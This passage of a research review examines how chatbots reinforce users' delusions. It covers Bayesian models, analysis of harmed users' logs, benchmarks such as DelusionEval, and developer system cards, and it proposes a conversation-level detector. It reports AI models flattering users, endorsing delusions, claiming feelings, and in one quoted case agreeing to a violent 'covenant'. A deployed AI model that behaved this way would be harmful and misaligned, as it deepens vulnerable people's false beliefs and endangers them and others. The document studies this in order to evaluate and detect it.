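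Banning invented evidence does not fully solve the problem. When she says "dangerous", a truthful sycophant can support her whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports that view, which happens in 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of rounds. An impartial chatbot would report such evidence in only 40% of rounds. As long as she keeps voicing the false view, most of the true evidence she sees will favor it.

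Chandra and colleagues also modeled users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how often it is. These users spiraled much less than unaware users, but still more than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy was frequent enough for them to notice, so they discounted the replies. They did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that presented only true evidence than with one that invented evidence, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

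The paper's title calls the user "ideal", but in the basic model she reasons perfectly from a false assumption, that the chatbot is impartial. She also has no other source of information, which fits an isolated user better than someone with a skeptical family. The results also depend on her starting belief of 50%. Someone who gave a 1% chance to the idea that she had awakened an AI would seldom voice it, and would need a net 23 supporting reports to reach 99%. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that spirals are rarer when the user starts with a stronger belief in the truth. Real people may also be more stubborn than a Bayesian, and so resist better. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how many people are at risk, though it does show that a spiral doesn't require faulty reasoning.

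### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion by a different derivation and then test it on people. They model a chatbot that draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world. In the model, users' beliefs get no closer to the truth on average, but each user grows more confident in their first guess.

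In the experiment, 557 online participants tried to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another sequence. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

| Chatbot's behavior | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% |
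| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that confirmed the guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instruction on how to choose | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. Because the researchers controlled the chatbot's behavior, the experiment provides better causal evidence than chat logs can. However, the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences was small enough that it could be due to chance, and more people dropped out of the random-sequence group than the confirming one. A wrong guess about numbers after five minutes is also very different from a delusion. Still, the experiment supports the narrower claim that a chatbot's choice of examples can keep people from discovering a mistake.

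Running the same experiment by feeding delusions to vulnerable people would be unethical, so Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, used a language model to simulate real Reddit users from their past posts. Over 34 turns, delusion-related language increased for simulated users based on people who had often posted in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. It stayed flat or declined for the others. Like the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, this one cannot show how a real person would react.

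### Four pathways in the real logs

Mehta and colleagues returned to the real logs of the 19 harmed users. They used Moore and colleagues' method of labeling to mark each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then asked how well earlier endorsements predict later ones. Their model has four pathways:

- Reinforcement runs from the chatbot to the user.
- Mirroring runs from the user to the chatbot.
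- Entrenchment runs from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones.
- Self-consistency runs from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones.

The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a message endorses a delusion. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and negative values mean less. With C for the chatbot and H for the human, the two equations are:

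log-odds for the user's next message = α_H + β_CH × z_CH + β_HH × z_HH

log-odds for the chatbot's next message = α_C + β_HC × z_HC + β_CC × z_CC

Each α is a speaker's baseline. Each z is the influence that has built up along one pathway, and β converts it into log-odds. Before each new message by the affected speaker, the model updates z:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new endorsements on that pathway)

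The decay rate λ controls how fast influence fades, and each z returns to zero when a new conversation starts. The new endorsements are inside the parentheses, so they decay once before they have any effect. The last column of the table therefore lists β multiplied by e^(−λ).

| Pathway | β (95% interval) | λ | Half-life, in the affected speaker's messages | Effect on the next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
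| Chatbot to user | 1.27 (0.98 to 1.55) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| User to chatbot | 2.57 (−3.16 to 8.31) | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| User to self | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.22) | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.24 (1.06 to 1.41) | 0.27 | 2.54 | 0.95 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. Their table supports the difference in duration better than the difference in strength. After the first decay, a user's endorsement adds 0.59 to the chatbot's log-odds, barely more than the 0.53 that a chatbot's endorsement adds to the user's. The interval for mirroring also includes zero, although they write that none of the four intervals does.

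The result for self-consistency is clearer. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's own earlier endorsements added 1.08 to its log-odds, while each of the other pathways added between 0.25 and 0.39. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

To test whether the chatbot influences the user at all, they fitted the model again without the chatbot-to-user pathway. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the data, fell from −128,601.92 to −130,105.75. Twice the difference is 3,007.66, far more than three extra parameters would produce by chance (p < 0.001). The chatbot's messages therefore help to predict what the user writes next, even after accounting for the user's earlier messages. But with about 181,000 user messages, even a weak relationship would pass this test, so we can infer little from it about the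 size of the effect.

### A worked example

The estimates give a better idea of size when converted into probabilities. An average user's baseline is −2.87, which is a probability of 5.4%. After one endorsing reply from the chatbot, z is e^(−0.87) = 0.42. The reply adds 1.27 × 0.42 = 0.53, so the log-odds rise to −2.34 and the probability to 8.8%. (Adding the full 1.27 would give 17%, but that ignores the first decay.)

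If the chatbot endorses the delusion in every reply, z rises until decay cancels each new addition, levelling off at e^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ)), or 0.72 on this pathway. This adds 0.92 to the user's baseline, giving a probability of 12.4%.

For the chatbot's influence on itself, the same calculation starts from log-odds of −2.56, a probability of 7.2%. One endorsement by the chatbot adds 0.95 and raises the probability to 16.6%. Because this influence fades slowly, z levels off much higher, at 3.23. That adds 4.00 to the starting log-odds and brings the probability to about 81%.

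| Whose next message | No earlier endorsements | After one by the chatbot | After a long run by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Chatbot | 7% | 17% | 81% |

These figures isolate one pathway at a time. If a user has also endorsed the delusion in every message for a long time, entrenchment alone would put the probability that they endorse it in the next message at 53%, and a chatbot that always agreed would raise it to 74%. In this model, an agreeing chatbot seldom converts a user who has shown no sign of the belief, but it makes an already committed user noticeably more likely to endorse it again.

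### Why prediction falls short of proof

One variable "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve a forecast of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. It can do this without being a cause, as a falling barometer improves the forecast of a storm. Mehta and colleagues use a test of this kind and say that it isn't definitive evidence of cause.

The subject of a conversation is one likely source of false influence, because the model includes a baseline for each person but not for each conversation. If a user discusses invoices in one chat and an awakened AI in another, endorsements from both the user and the chatbot will cluster in the second chat simply because of its subject. That clustering can appear in the model's estimates as influence. This could inflate the estimates for all four pathways, especially the slowly fading ones.

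The user's state of mind could also drive the escalation. Someone who is sleeping less each night may write with growing conviction whatever the chatbot replies. Controlling for the user's earlier messages should in principle account for this, but the labels on those messages are too rough. When human raters checked a sample, they found that only 67% of the user messages the LLM judge had marked as delusional were delusional, and that the judge had missed a fifth of the delusional messages. Chatbots often restate what a user has just said, so a reply may contain information about the user's belief that the label on the user's message missed. The reply would then help predict the user's next message without having influenced it.

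The labeling could also create links between messages. The judge read three earlier messages along with each one it scored, so an endorsement in one message may have made it more likely to find an endorsement in the next. And yes-or-no labels measure how often someone endorses a belief, not how firmly they hold it.

Influences on the chatbot are the easiest to test properly. A researcher can take a real log, replace the chatbot's earlier endorsements with skeptical replies, and have the model write the next message, without putting anyone at risk. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) already replay real histories to newer models, and they found more delusion-linked replies when the histories were longer. Influences on the user are harder to test. Mehta and colleagues rule out experiments that try to recreate delusions, but a safer trial could randomly assign some heavy users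 a chatbot that endorses less of what they say and track what they come to believe.

Mehta and colleagues also recommend a separate test of whether a chatbot can correct course after endorsing a user's delusion. Most evaluations present a model with a delusional user and score its reply. The recommendation doesn't depend on proving that chatbots change users' beliefs.

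## Do current models still do this?

The harmed users' logs came mostly from the now-retired GPT-4o. In most tests, newer models endorse delusions less often than GPT-4o did. But some still endorse them in a large share of their replies. Results also vary by test, and a model that looks safe in one can look much worse in another.

### Three ways to test a chatbot

The tests differ mainly in where the user's messages come from.

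| Method | Who writes the user's messages | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted conversation | The researchers, in advance | Every model gets the same messages | The user never reacts to what the model writes |
| Simulated user | Another language model, during the test | The tested model can change the course of the conversation | The simulated user may not behave like a person |
| Replay | Real users, in past conversations | The messages are genuine | The tested model cannot change the course of the conversation |

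Two tests from 2025, Psychosis-bench and Spiral-Bench, led to many of the later ones. Psychosis-bench, by Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, uses short scripted exchanges to measure whether a model confirms a delusion, enables harm or directs the user to help. Many models confirmed the delusions. In Spiral-Bench, by the independent researcher Sam Paech, a language model plays the user and holds a 20-turn conversation with the tested model from each of 30 opening prompts. A judge scores every reply for nine behaviors, including pushback, escalation and delusion reinforcement (the method is described in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). All the models Paech tested reinforced delusions.

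Scripts remain useful for comparing several models from one developer. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent identical messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 scenarios about distress and attachment to a chatbot. An automated judge scored GPT-5-mini higher than GPT-4o for detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41 out of 10) but slightly lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). None of the scenarios involved delusion, so they cannot show whether a model would join in a false belief.

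### Replaying real conversations

DelusionEval, which Moore and colleagues published in August 2026, is the main test built on real conversations. They searched the harmed users' logs for excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging violence. After eight team members read the candidates, the team kept 589 excerpts from 18 people. It used some of them for more than one behavior, which gave 677 test items with 12,591 messages.

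The replay has four steps:

1. The tested model receives the history up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply.
2. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, scores the reply for the behavior in question.
3. The researchers discard the reply and put the original chatbot's reply back.
4. The model receives the history up to the user's next message, and the process repeats.

In the invented porch-light exchange, a tested model might suggest that the bulb is loose. At the next step, its context would still contain the old chatbot's remark about a second house, followed by the man's question about who lives there.

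As in the study of the logs, a reply counts as showing the behavior if its score reaches a cutoff. The model's result for behavior *a* is:

S_a = (Σ_h Σ_u s_{a,h,u}) / (Σ_h U_h)

Here s is 1 if the reply to user message u in history h shows the behavior and 0 if it does not, and U_h is the number of user messages in that history. If one history has ten user messages and four flagged replies, and another has eight user messages and one flagged reply, the result is 5/18, or about 28%.

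The table gives the results for five behaviors, as percentages of replies. The first row shows what the original chatbots wrote.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Facilitates violence | Discourages violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 14.6 | 19.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
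| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 2.8 | 20.1 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning | 19.8 | 24.2 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 14.9 | 20.6 | 37.4 |

The original replies are a misleading baseline because the researchers chose these histories for their bad replies. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. The second run lacked features of the original product, such as memory and the developer's instructions, which may explain some of that drop. A fairer measure of OpenAI's progress is the decrease from 36.7% in GPT-4o's second run to 1.2% for GPT-5.4, which is still very large.

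Progress has been uneven. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in 18.5% of its replies, about half GPT-4o's rate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed them less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.1% against 59.8%), but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed them more often than its predecessor (61.9% against 47.7%). A model that rarely endorses delusions can still fail to respond protectively. The small Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in 9.0% of its replies but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%.

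Larger models are not consistently safer. One user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 Mini answered that it had no feelings in the human sense, but the full GPT-5.4 wrote, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset."

Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made little difference. Its rate for the group of delusional behaviors fell by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval from -5.5 to +0.4). Qwen's written reasoning suggests one way that extra reasoning can fail, because the model often justified its replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was alive "within the narrative". It then answered the user as a loving being with a mission. The user had talked of traveling the world to tell people about the chatbot's "inception", which suggests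 that she did not think it was fiction.

The results on violence rest on very few people. The histories for facilitating violence come from four users, and so do those for discouraging it. Even so, some of the replies are alarming. When a user demanded the blood of OpenAI's chief executive in exchange for the chatbot's, a Grok model replied, "Then the covenant is sealed."

### What longer histories change

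Twenty messages are a small part of a conversation that lasts for weeks. Moore and colleagues therefore added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation to some histories and tested GPT-5.4 again. With 350 added messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. (Their abstract does not name the model for this result, but the starting figure matches GPT-5.4's 70.0% in the table.)

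Both figures include replies to messages that may not have called for such a response, because the formula counts every user message in a history, and a person who writes about suicide may write about something else two messages later. The change between the figures is therefore more informative than either one. But the second figure covers only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages available, and people in very long conversations may differ from the rest. The self-harm histories also come from only six users.

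A longer history might matter simply because it contains more bad replies for the model to stay consistent with. To separate this from length, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression:

probability of the behavior = α + β_d × (added messages / 100) + β_p × (share of earlier chatbot replies with the behavior / 0.1) + error

β_d is the effect of 100 more messages when the share of earlier replies with the behavior stays the same. It came to about 4 percentage points for delusional behaviors, 6 for romantic and friendly ones, and −4 for discouraging harm. For sycophancy and for facilitating harm, the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Length therefore seems to matter beyond the share of bad replies. However, the regression does not control for the user's own messages, and a user who sounds more convinced in the added messages could also draw out worse replies.

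### How conversations escalate with a simulated user

A replay can show that long histories produce worse replies, but not how a model would get into such a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead had nine chatbots hold new conversations with 30 simulated users, played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each user combined one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with one of six aims, such as having a belief validated or getting help with a risky plan. Each user talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge rated how concerning each reply was from 1 to 10.

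Ratings were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and they also rose fastest for those users as the conversation went on. A clustering algorithm sorted the conversations into four trajectories:

- Low-risk conversations hardly escalated.
- Gradual escalation built up over several turns.
- Early escalation began after the first turn, and the rating stayed high.
- In recovery, the rating rose and then fell.

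The researchers chose the number of groups, so finding exactly four means little. The design also exaggerates escalation. A model played the user with instructions to provoke a failure, and the conversation stopped when that model rated its attempt a success. Failed conversations therefore tend to end at their worst point, before the chatbot has a chance to recover.

The researchers also replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies over the next five turns were about 0.4 points less concerning. This is experimental evidence that a chatbot's bad reply makes its later replies worse, which the statistical analysis of the real logs could only suggest. Part of the effect may have come from the simulated user responding to a calmer message.

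Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (best) average rating, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer, except in the Grok family. Because Claude models also played the users and judged the replies, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its rating rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

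"Clinically validated" in the paper's title refers mainly to the judge. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the judge and 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge therefore agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, but clinicians do not agree closely on what is concerning. Nobody has checked whether the ratings predict harm to patients.

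### Delusion or distress?

Most people in a delusional spiral are also distressed, so a chatbot's poor reply could be a failure to handle either the delusion or the distress. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by running matched pairs of conversations with 30 fictional users, based on features of 40 reported cases. In both versions, the simulated user grows more distressed over 16 turns and ends by disclosing thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. In one version, the user also has a delusion about a sentient AI, dependence on an AI or a spiritual mission. The study ran 4,200 conversations with six models, including trials of different instructions to the models.

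When the conversation contained no delusion, every model confirmed delusional content in fewer than 6% of its replies. When it did contain one, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed below 5%, but Llama-3.3-70B reached 41% and three smaller models reached 53% to 61%.

The delusion also affected how often models directed the user to help. During the last four turns, when the user was at greatest risk, the small model OLMo-3-7B did so in 37.2% of its replies when the user was distressed and in 8.3% when the user was also deluded. By contrast, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B did so more often when the user was also deluded.

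The weaker models recognized the user's distress. When told to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns with a delusion and at least 93% of those without. Aquilina and colleagues call this a recognition-intervention gap and suspect it comes from accepting the user's premises turn after turn. Longer runs of acceptance correlated with less help for deluded users (−0.44) but slightly more for users who were only distressed (0.26).

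Aquilina and colleagues think that differences in training data may explain why the two proprietary models differed from the four with downloadable weights. But in DelusionEval, the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often than the downloadable Qwen3.5-397B, so whether a model's weights are public is a poor guide to its safety. The matched conversations also include no delusions of persecution, which is a serious gap for anyone concerned about violence because several of the known violent cases involve a user who felt spied on or threatened.

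### The app and the API

Most of these tests reach the model through an API, which lets a program send it messages directly. Ordinary users reach it through an app, which may add instructions, memory and safety filters. Kirgis and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, tested how much this difference matters. They ran 14 opening prompts from Spiral-Bench with GPT-4o and GPT-5, each in both the ChatGPT interface and the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants copied the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded every reply for eight behaviors, each with a strength from 1 to 3.

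GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the interface. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the interface than through the API. Researchers therefore cannot correct API results by assuming that the interface is always safer or always less safe.

In the interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behavior as GPT-5. The two referred users to help at similar rates, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end of the conversation, when a user who is getting worse would need them more. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

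The same API model also changed over time. In Paech's tests of GPT-5 in August 2025, negative behavior was about ten times as common as positive behavior on these 14 prompts. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, the ratio was roughly reversed. An OpenAI update is a likely cause. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, published that month, reports that experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. A published score can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

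### Why the same model gets different results

Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of its replies to Aquilina and colleagues' simulated deluded users, but it endorsed them in 11.9% of its replies in DelusionEval. The main reason is probably the different conversation history in each test. With the simulated users, Haiku wrote all of the chatbot's replies itself, and it was directing most deluded users to help by the first sign of distress. In DelusionEval, it took over replayed conversations in which another chatbot had already agreed with the user many times.

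A replay can make a model look worse than it would in normal use, because the model might rarely reach such a point by itself. It can also make a model look better, because its bad replies are discarded before they can affect later ones. Both tests reflect real situations, since new users start from nothing, while people who continue an old conversation after a company upgrades its model bring the old replies along.

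Simulated users introduce a different error because they don't always behave like real people. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while continuing to chat. GPT-5 responded as if this were plausible. Clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study rated only 1% of exchanges as clearly artificial. This suggests that individual messages are mostly realistic, but it is weaker evidence about whole conversations, since a simulated user doesn't lose sleep, argue with relatives or return every night for a month.

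The judges also differ in what they score and how much of the conversation they receive. Aquilina and colleagues gave their judge up to three earlier turns, while DelusionEval's judge received the whole history. In an earlier check, GPT-5.1 matched human labels about 80% of the time on DelusionEval's 16 behaviors. Errors at that rate matter most for rare behaviors, where a few false alarms can account for much of the total. Large gaps, such as the one between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 on endorsing delusions, are much more reliable than differences of one or two points.

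### What the newest system cards report

Evidence on the successors to the models in these studies comes mostly from system cards, where developers publish their own safety tests. Since October 2025, OpenAI has used a mental health test that its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines as covering conversations with signs of "isolated delusions, psychosis, or mania". The company now also runs the test with simulated users and reports the share of replies that comply with its policies.

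OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August card, compares two new ChatGPT models with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The first three rows come from conversations with simulated users, and the last two come from difficult conversations based on real use.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
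| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Violent illicit behavior | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Extremism | 94.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Sol's violations in the self-harm test rose from 3.3% of replies to 9.9%. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression, but says it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. It says it is investigating the difference. OpenAI built the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. A model may also score well on mental health and still be quite sycophantic, because a reply can flatter a user without violating a policy.

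OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test closer to the problem of a violent narrative. It uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can become clear from the whole conversation, but usually not from any single message. OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on every set of conversations. It also says the model acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks for help planning a violent attack. These gains do not show that the model would decline to endorse a user's grievance, which is a different skill from recognizing a hidden plan.

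Anthropic's recent results are mixed. It found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It says it largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that include user wellbeing. It also reports that the later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and performed about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. The claude.ai instructions again improved the results. Apps that other companies build on the same model do not automatically include those instructions, so their users may get less cautious responses.

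## What signals in a conversation could a system detect?

Even a model that does well in safety tests will have some conversations that go wrong, so companies also monitor what users and chatbots write. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. This requires software to recognize a fixation from text alone.

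### From warning behaviors to text

*Unifying the Extremes* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues, who in 2014 proposed using text analysis to find the warning behaviors of leakage, fixation and identification in online writing. Unlike a forum post, a chatbot conversation has two authors, so a system can look for signals in both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

The table lists signals a system could detect, drawn from threat assessment and the chat log studies. The examples use two invented users from earlier sections, the man who blames his former manager and the man with the flickering porch light. "Tested" means that Moore and colleagues or Mehta and colleagues compared an LLM judge's labels with human labels on real chat logs.

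| Who | Signal | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | States an intent to harm someone (leakage) | He writes that he is going to hurt the manager. | Tested: people confirmed 82 of 133 flags |
| User | Narrows onto one target or cause (fixation) | Every subject leads back to the manager. | Proposal |
| User | Identifies with past attackers | He calls an earlier attacker a hero. | Proposal |
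| User | Uses last-resort language | He writes that there is nothing left to try. | Proposal |
| User | Withdraws from other people | He writes that nobody else listens. | Tested: people confirmed 9 of 10 flags |
| User | Moves from feelings to preparation | He stops asking why he lost his job and starts asking about the manager's week. | Proposal |
| Chatbot | Endorses a delusion | It agrees that the porch light is a code. | Tested: 75% of flags correct, 82% of real cases found |
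| Chatbot | Adds to the plot | It suggests that a second house is answering. | Proposal |
| Chatbot | Dismisses counterevidence | It explains away the loose bulb. | Inconclusive: the check had no confirmed example |
| Chatbot | Claims a unique bond | It tells him that it understands him as no one else does. | Tested: people confirmed 7 of 11 flags |
| Both | Take up and enlarge each other's ideas | He asks who lives in the second house, and it invents a family. | Proposal |

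These tests show how well a judge recognizes a signal. They don't show that the signal predicts an attack or an illness.

Some of the proposed signals resemble measures that have been tested. *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, 2026) evaluates a way to measure identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group or cause, from a person's language. This is close to the identification warning behavior, but a person can feel at one with a group without admiring any attacker, or admire an attacker without belonging to a group. For the joint signal, Mehta and colleagues' model measures how each side's endorsements predict the other's, but not whether either side made the idea bigger.

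Detecting when a chatbot adds to the plot of a user's delusion would need a new label. In Moore and colleagues' inventory, the label for restating a user's message excludes replies that add new content. The label for endorsing a delusion doesn't separate agreement from addition. If a man already believes that a light is a code, it would apply equally to a reply that says "the light is a code" and to one that gives him a new belief, such as "a second house is answering."

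### What text cannot show

Some warning behaviors happen outside the conversation. A man who hits a stranger (novel aggression) may never mention it to a chatbot, and he may stop sending messages during an energy burst. A system could treat that silence as a signal, but most people who stop writing have finished what they were doing.

Other behaviors are only partly visible to the system. Fixation involves a decline in work and social life, but the chatbot has only the user's account of both. It learns about offline preparation, such as visiting a place or buying supplies, or a threat posted to a target, only if the user mentions it. A user who suspects that someone is reading the conversation can also leave out his plans.

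### Why a filter that reads one message at a time falls short

Many safety filters judge each user message and its reply separately. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the kind of conversation that such a filter misses. Let g be a risk score for one turn read alone, and let G be a score for the same turn that also takes the earlier turns into account. The filter misses a conversation that breaks a policy as a whole if:

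highest g in the conversation < τ, but highest G in the conversation ≥ θ

τ and θ are the thresholds at which each score triggers an alarm. Mishra and colleagues' own system tracks how far the conversation has drifted from its opening subject, how much sensitive information has built up, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often.

One system was trained on artificial conversations and tested on 972 conversations with messages written by people. Its reported AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen unsafe conversation above a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.919. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two general-purpose safety models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, scored 0.695 and 0.997 respectively.

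Qwen3Guard's result suggests that a capable model that reads the whole conversation may not need a separate running score. But every conversation in that test had only three user messages, whereas the longest in the harmed users' logs had 5,067 messages in total. Rereading a conversation that long after every reply would take a lot of computation. The test's unsafe conversations were also attempts to get prohibited content out of a model, so the test provides little evidence about delusions.

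Mishra and colleagues also found that in another data set, every unsafe conversation had three user turns and every safe one had one, so a program that only counted turns got a perfect score. A detector of delusional spirals could similarly rely on length, because many spirals are very long. A fair test would include equally long conversations on the same subjects with users who came to no harm.

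### A detector in four steps

A detector for co-building could combine methods that researchers have mostly tested separately. The combination below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. **Score each message in context.** As in Moore and colleagues' study, an LLM judge reads the new message with a few earlier ones and rates it from 0 to 10 on each signal. It has to give a reason and quote the relevant words before it gives a score, so a person can check its work.
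2. **Add up the scores, with decay.** After each exchange, the system updates a running total: new total = 0.8 × old total + user's highest score + chatbot's highest score. An exchange counts for about half as much after three more exchanges and a tenth as much after ten.
3. **Compare the total with the user's own history.** The system subtracts the user's usual total and divides by its standard deviation, which measures how much the total normally varies. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) proposes a related method for security analysts, which tracks one person's statements over time and raises an alert when they seem to be heading toward extremism.
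4. **Send the case to a person.** In this example, the system does so when the total is above 20 and at least four standard deviations above the user's usual level.

Suppose the man who blames his former manager has used a chatbot for months, mostly for practical tasks. His total is usually about 5, with a standard deviation of 4. Over two weeks he has the exchanges below.

| Exchange | What the man writes | How the chatbot replies | User score | Chatbot score | Running total | Standard deviations above usual |
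|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for help with a job application | Drafts it | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | Mentions that his last manager forced him out | Sympathizes | 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Returns to the manager and says his friends are tired of hearing about it | Says it understands him in a way they don't | 3 | 4 | 11.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Asks why the manager chose him | Suggests that the manager had planned it for months | 3 | 5 | 16.9 | 3.0 |
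| 5 | Decides that his colleagues were in on the plan | Calls their silence a confirmation | 4 | 5 | 22.5 | 4.4 |
| 6 | Mentions that, according to his sister, the firm cut the whole team | Says the firm would want her to think so | 2 | 6 | 26.0 | 5.3 |
| 7 | Says he has run out of ways to be heard, and asks when the old office opens | Says he has been patient long enough, and gives the hours | 6 | 5 | 31.8 | 6.7 |

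A filter that flags any single message scoring 7 or more flags nothing, because the highest score is 6. The question about opening hours would score close to 0 if the judge read it alone, since customers ask it every day. The running total raises an alert at the fifth exchange, before the man mentions having run out of options.

The sixth exchange shows why the chatbot's messages need scores too. The man brings in a fact that could correct the story, and the worrying part is the chatbot's reply. If the system added up only his scores, starting from half the usual total, the result would stay at 9.7 from the fifth exchange to the sixth. Another reason to watch the chatbot closely comes from *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, in which Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who grew more heated and more determined to justify themselves. The chatbots became more likely to fail as the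 emotion escalated.

Comparing a user's total with their own history prevents some false alarms. If a crime novelist's total is usually 20, with a standard deviation of 5, a total of 22.5 is only half a standard deviation above normal. But a new user has no history, and someone who arrives with a firm delusion will have a high usual total from the start. If a user's total rises slowly, their usual total can also rise with it, unless the system keeps an early period for comparison.

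The same scores could come from a man whose manager and colleagues really did plot against him, because the judge reads only the conversation and cannot check what happened at his workplace. At the fifth exchange, a reviewer would have good reason to look at what the chatbot was telling the user, though little evidence that the user was planning violence.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described a small team that reviews conversations in which the company detects a user planning to harm others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that staff investigate cases with signs of potentially serious harm more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the overall risk. This resembles the structured professional judgment that threat assessors use.

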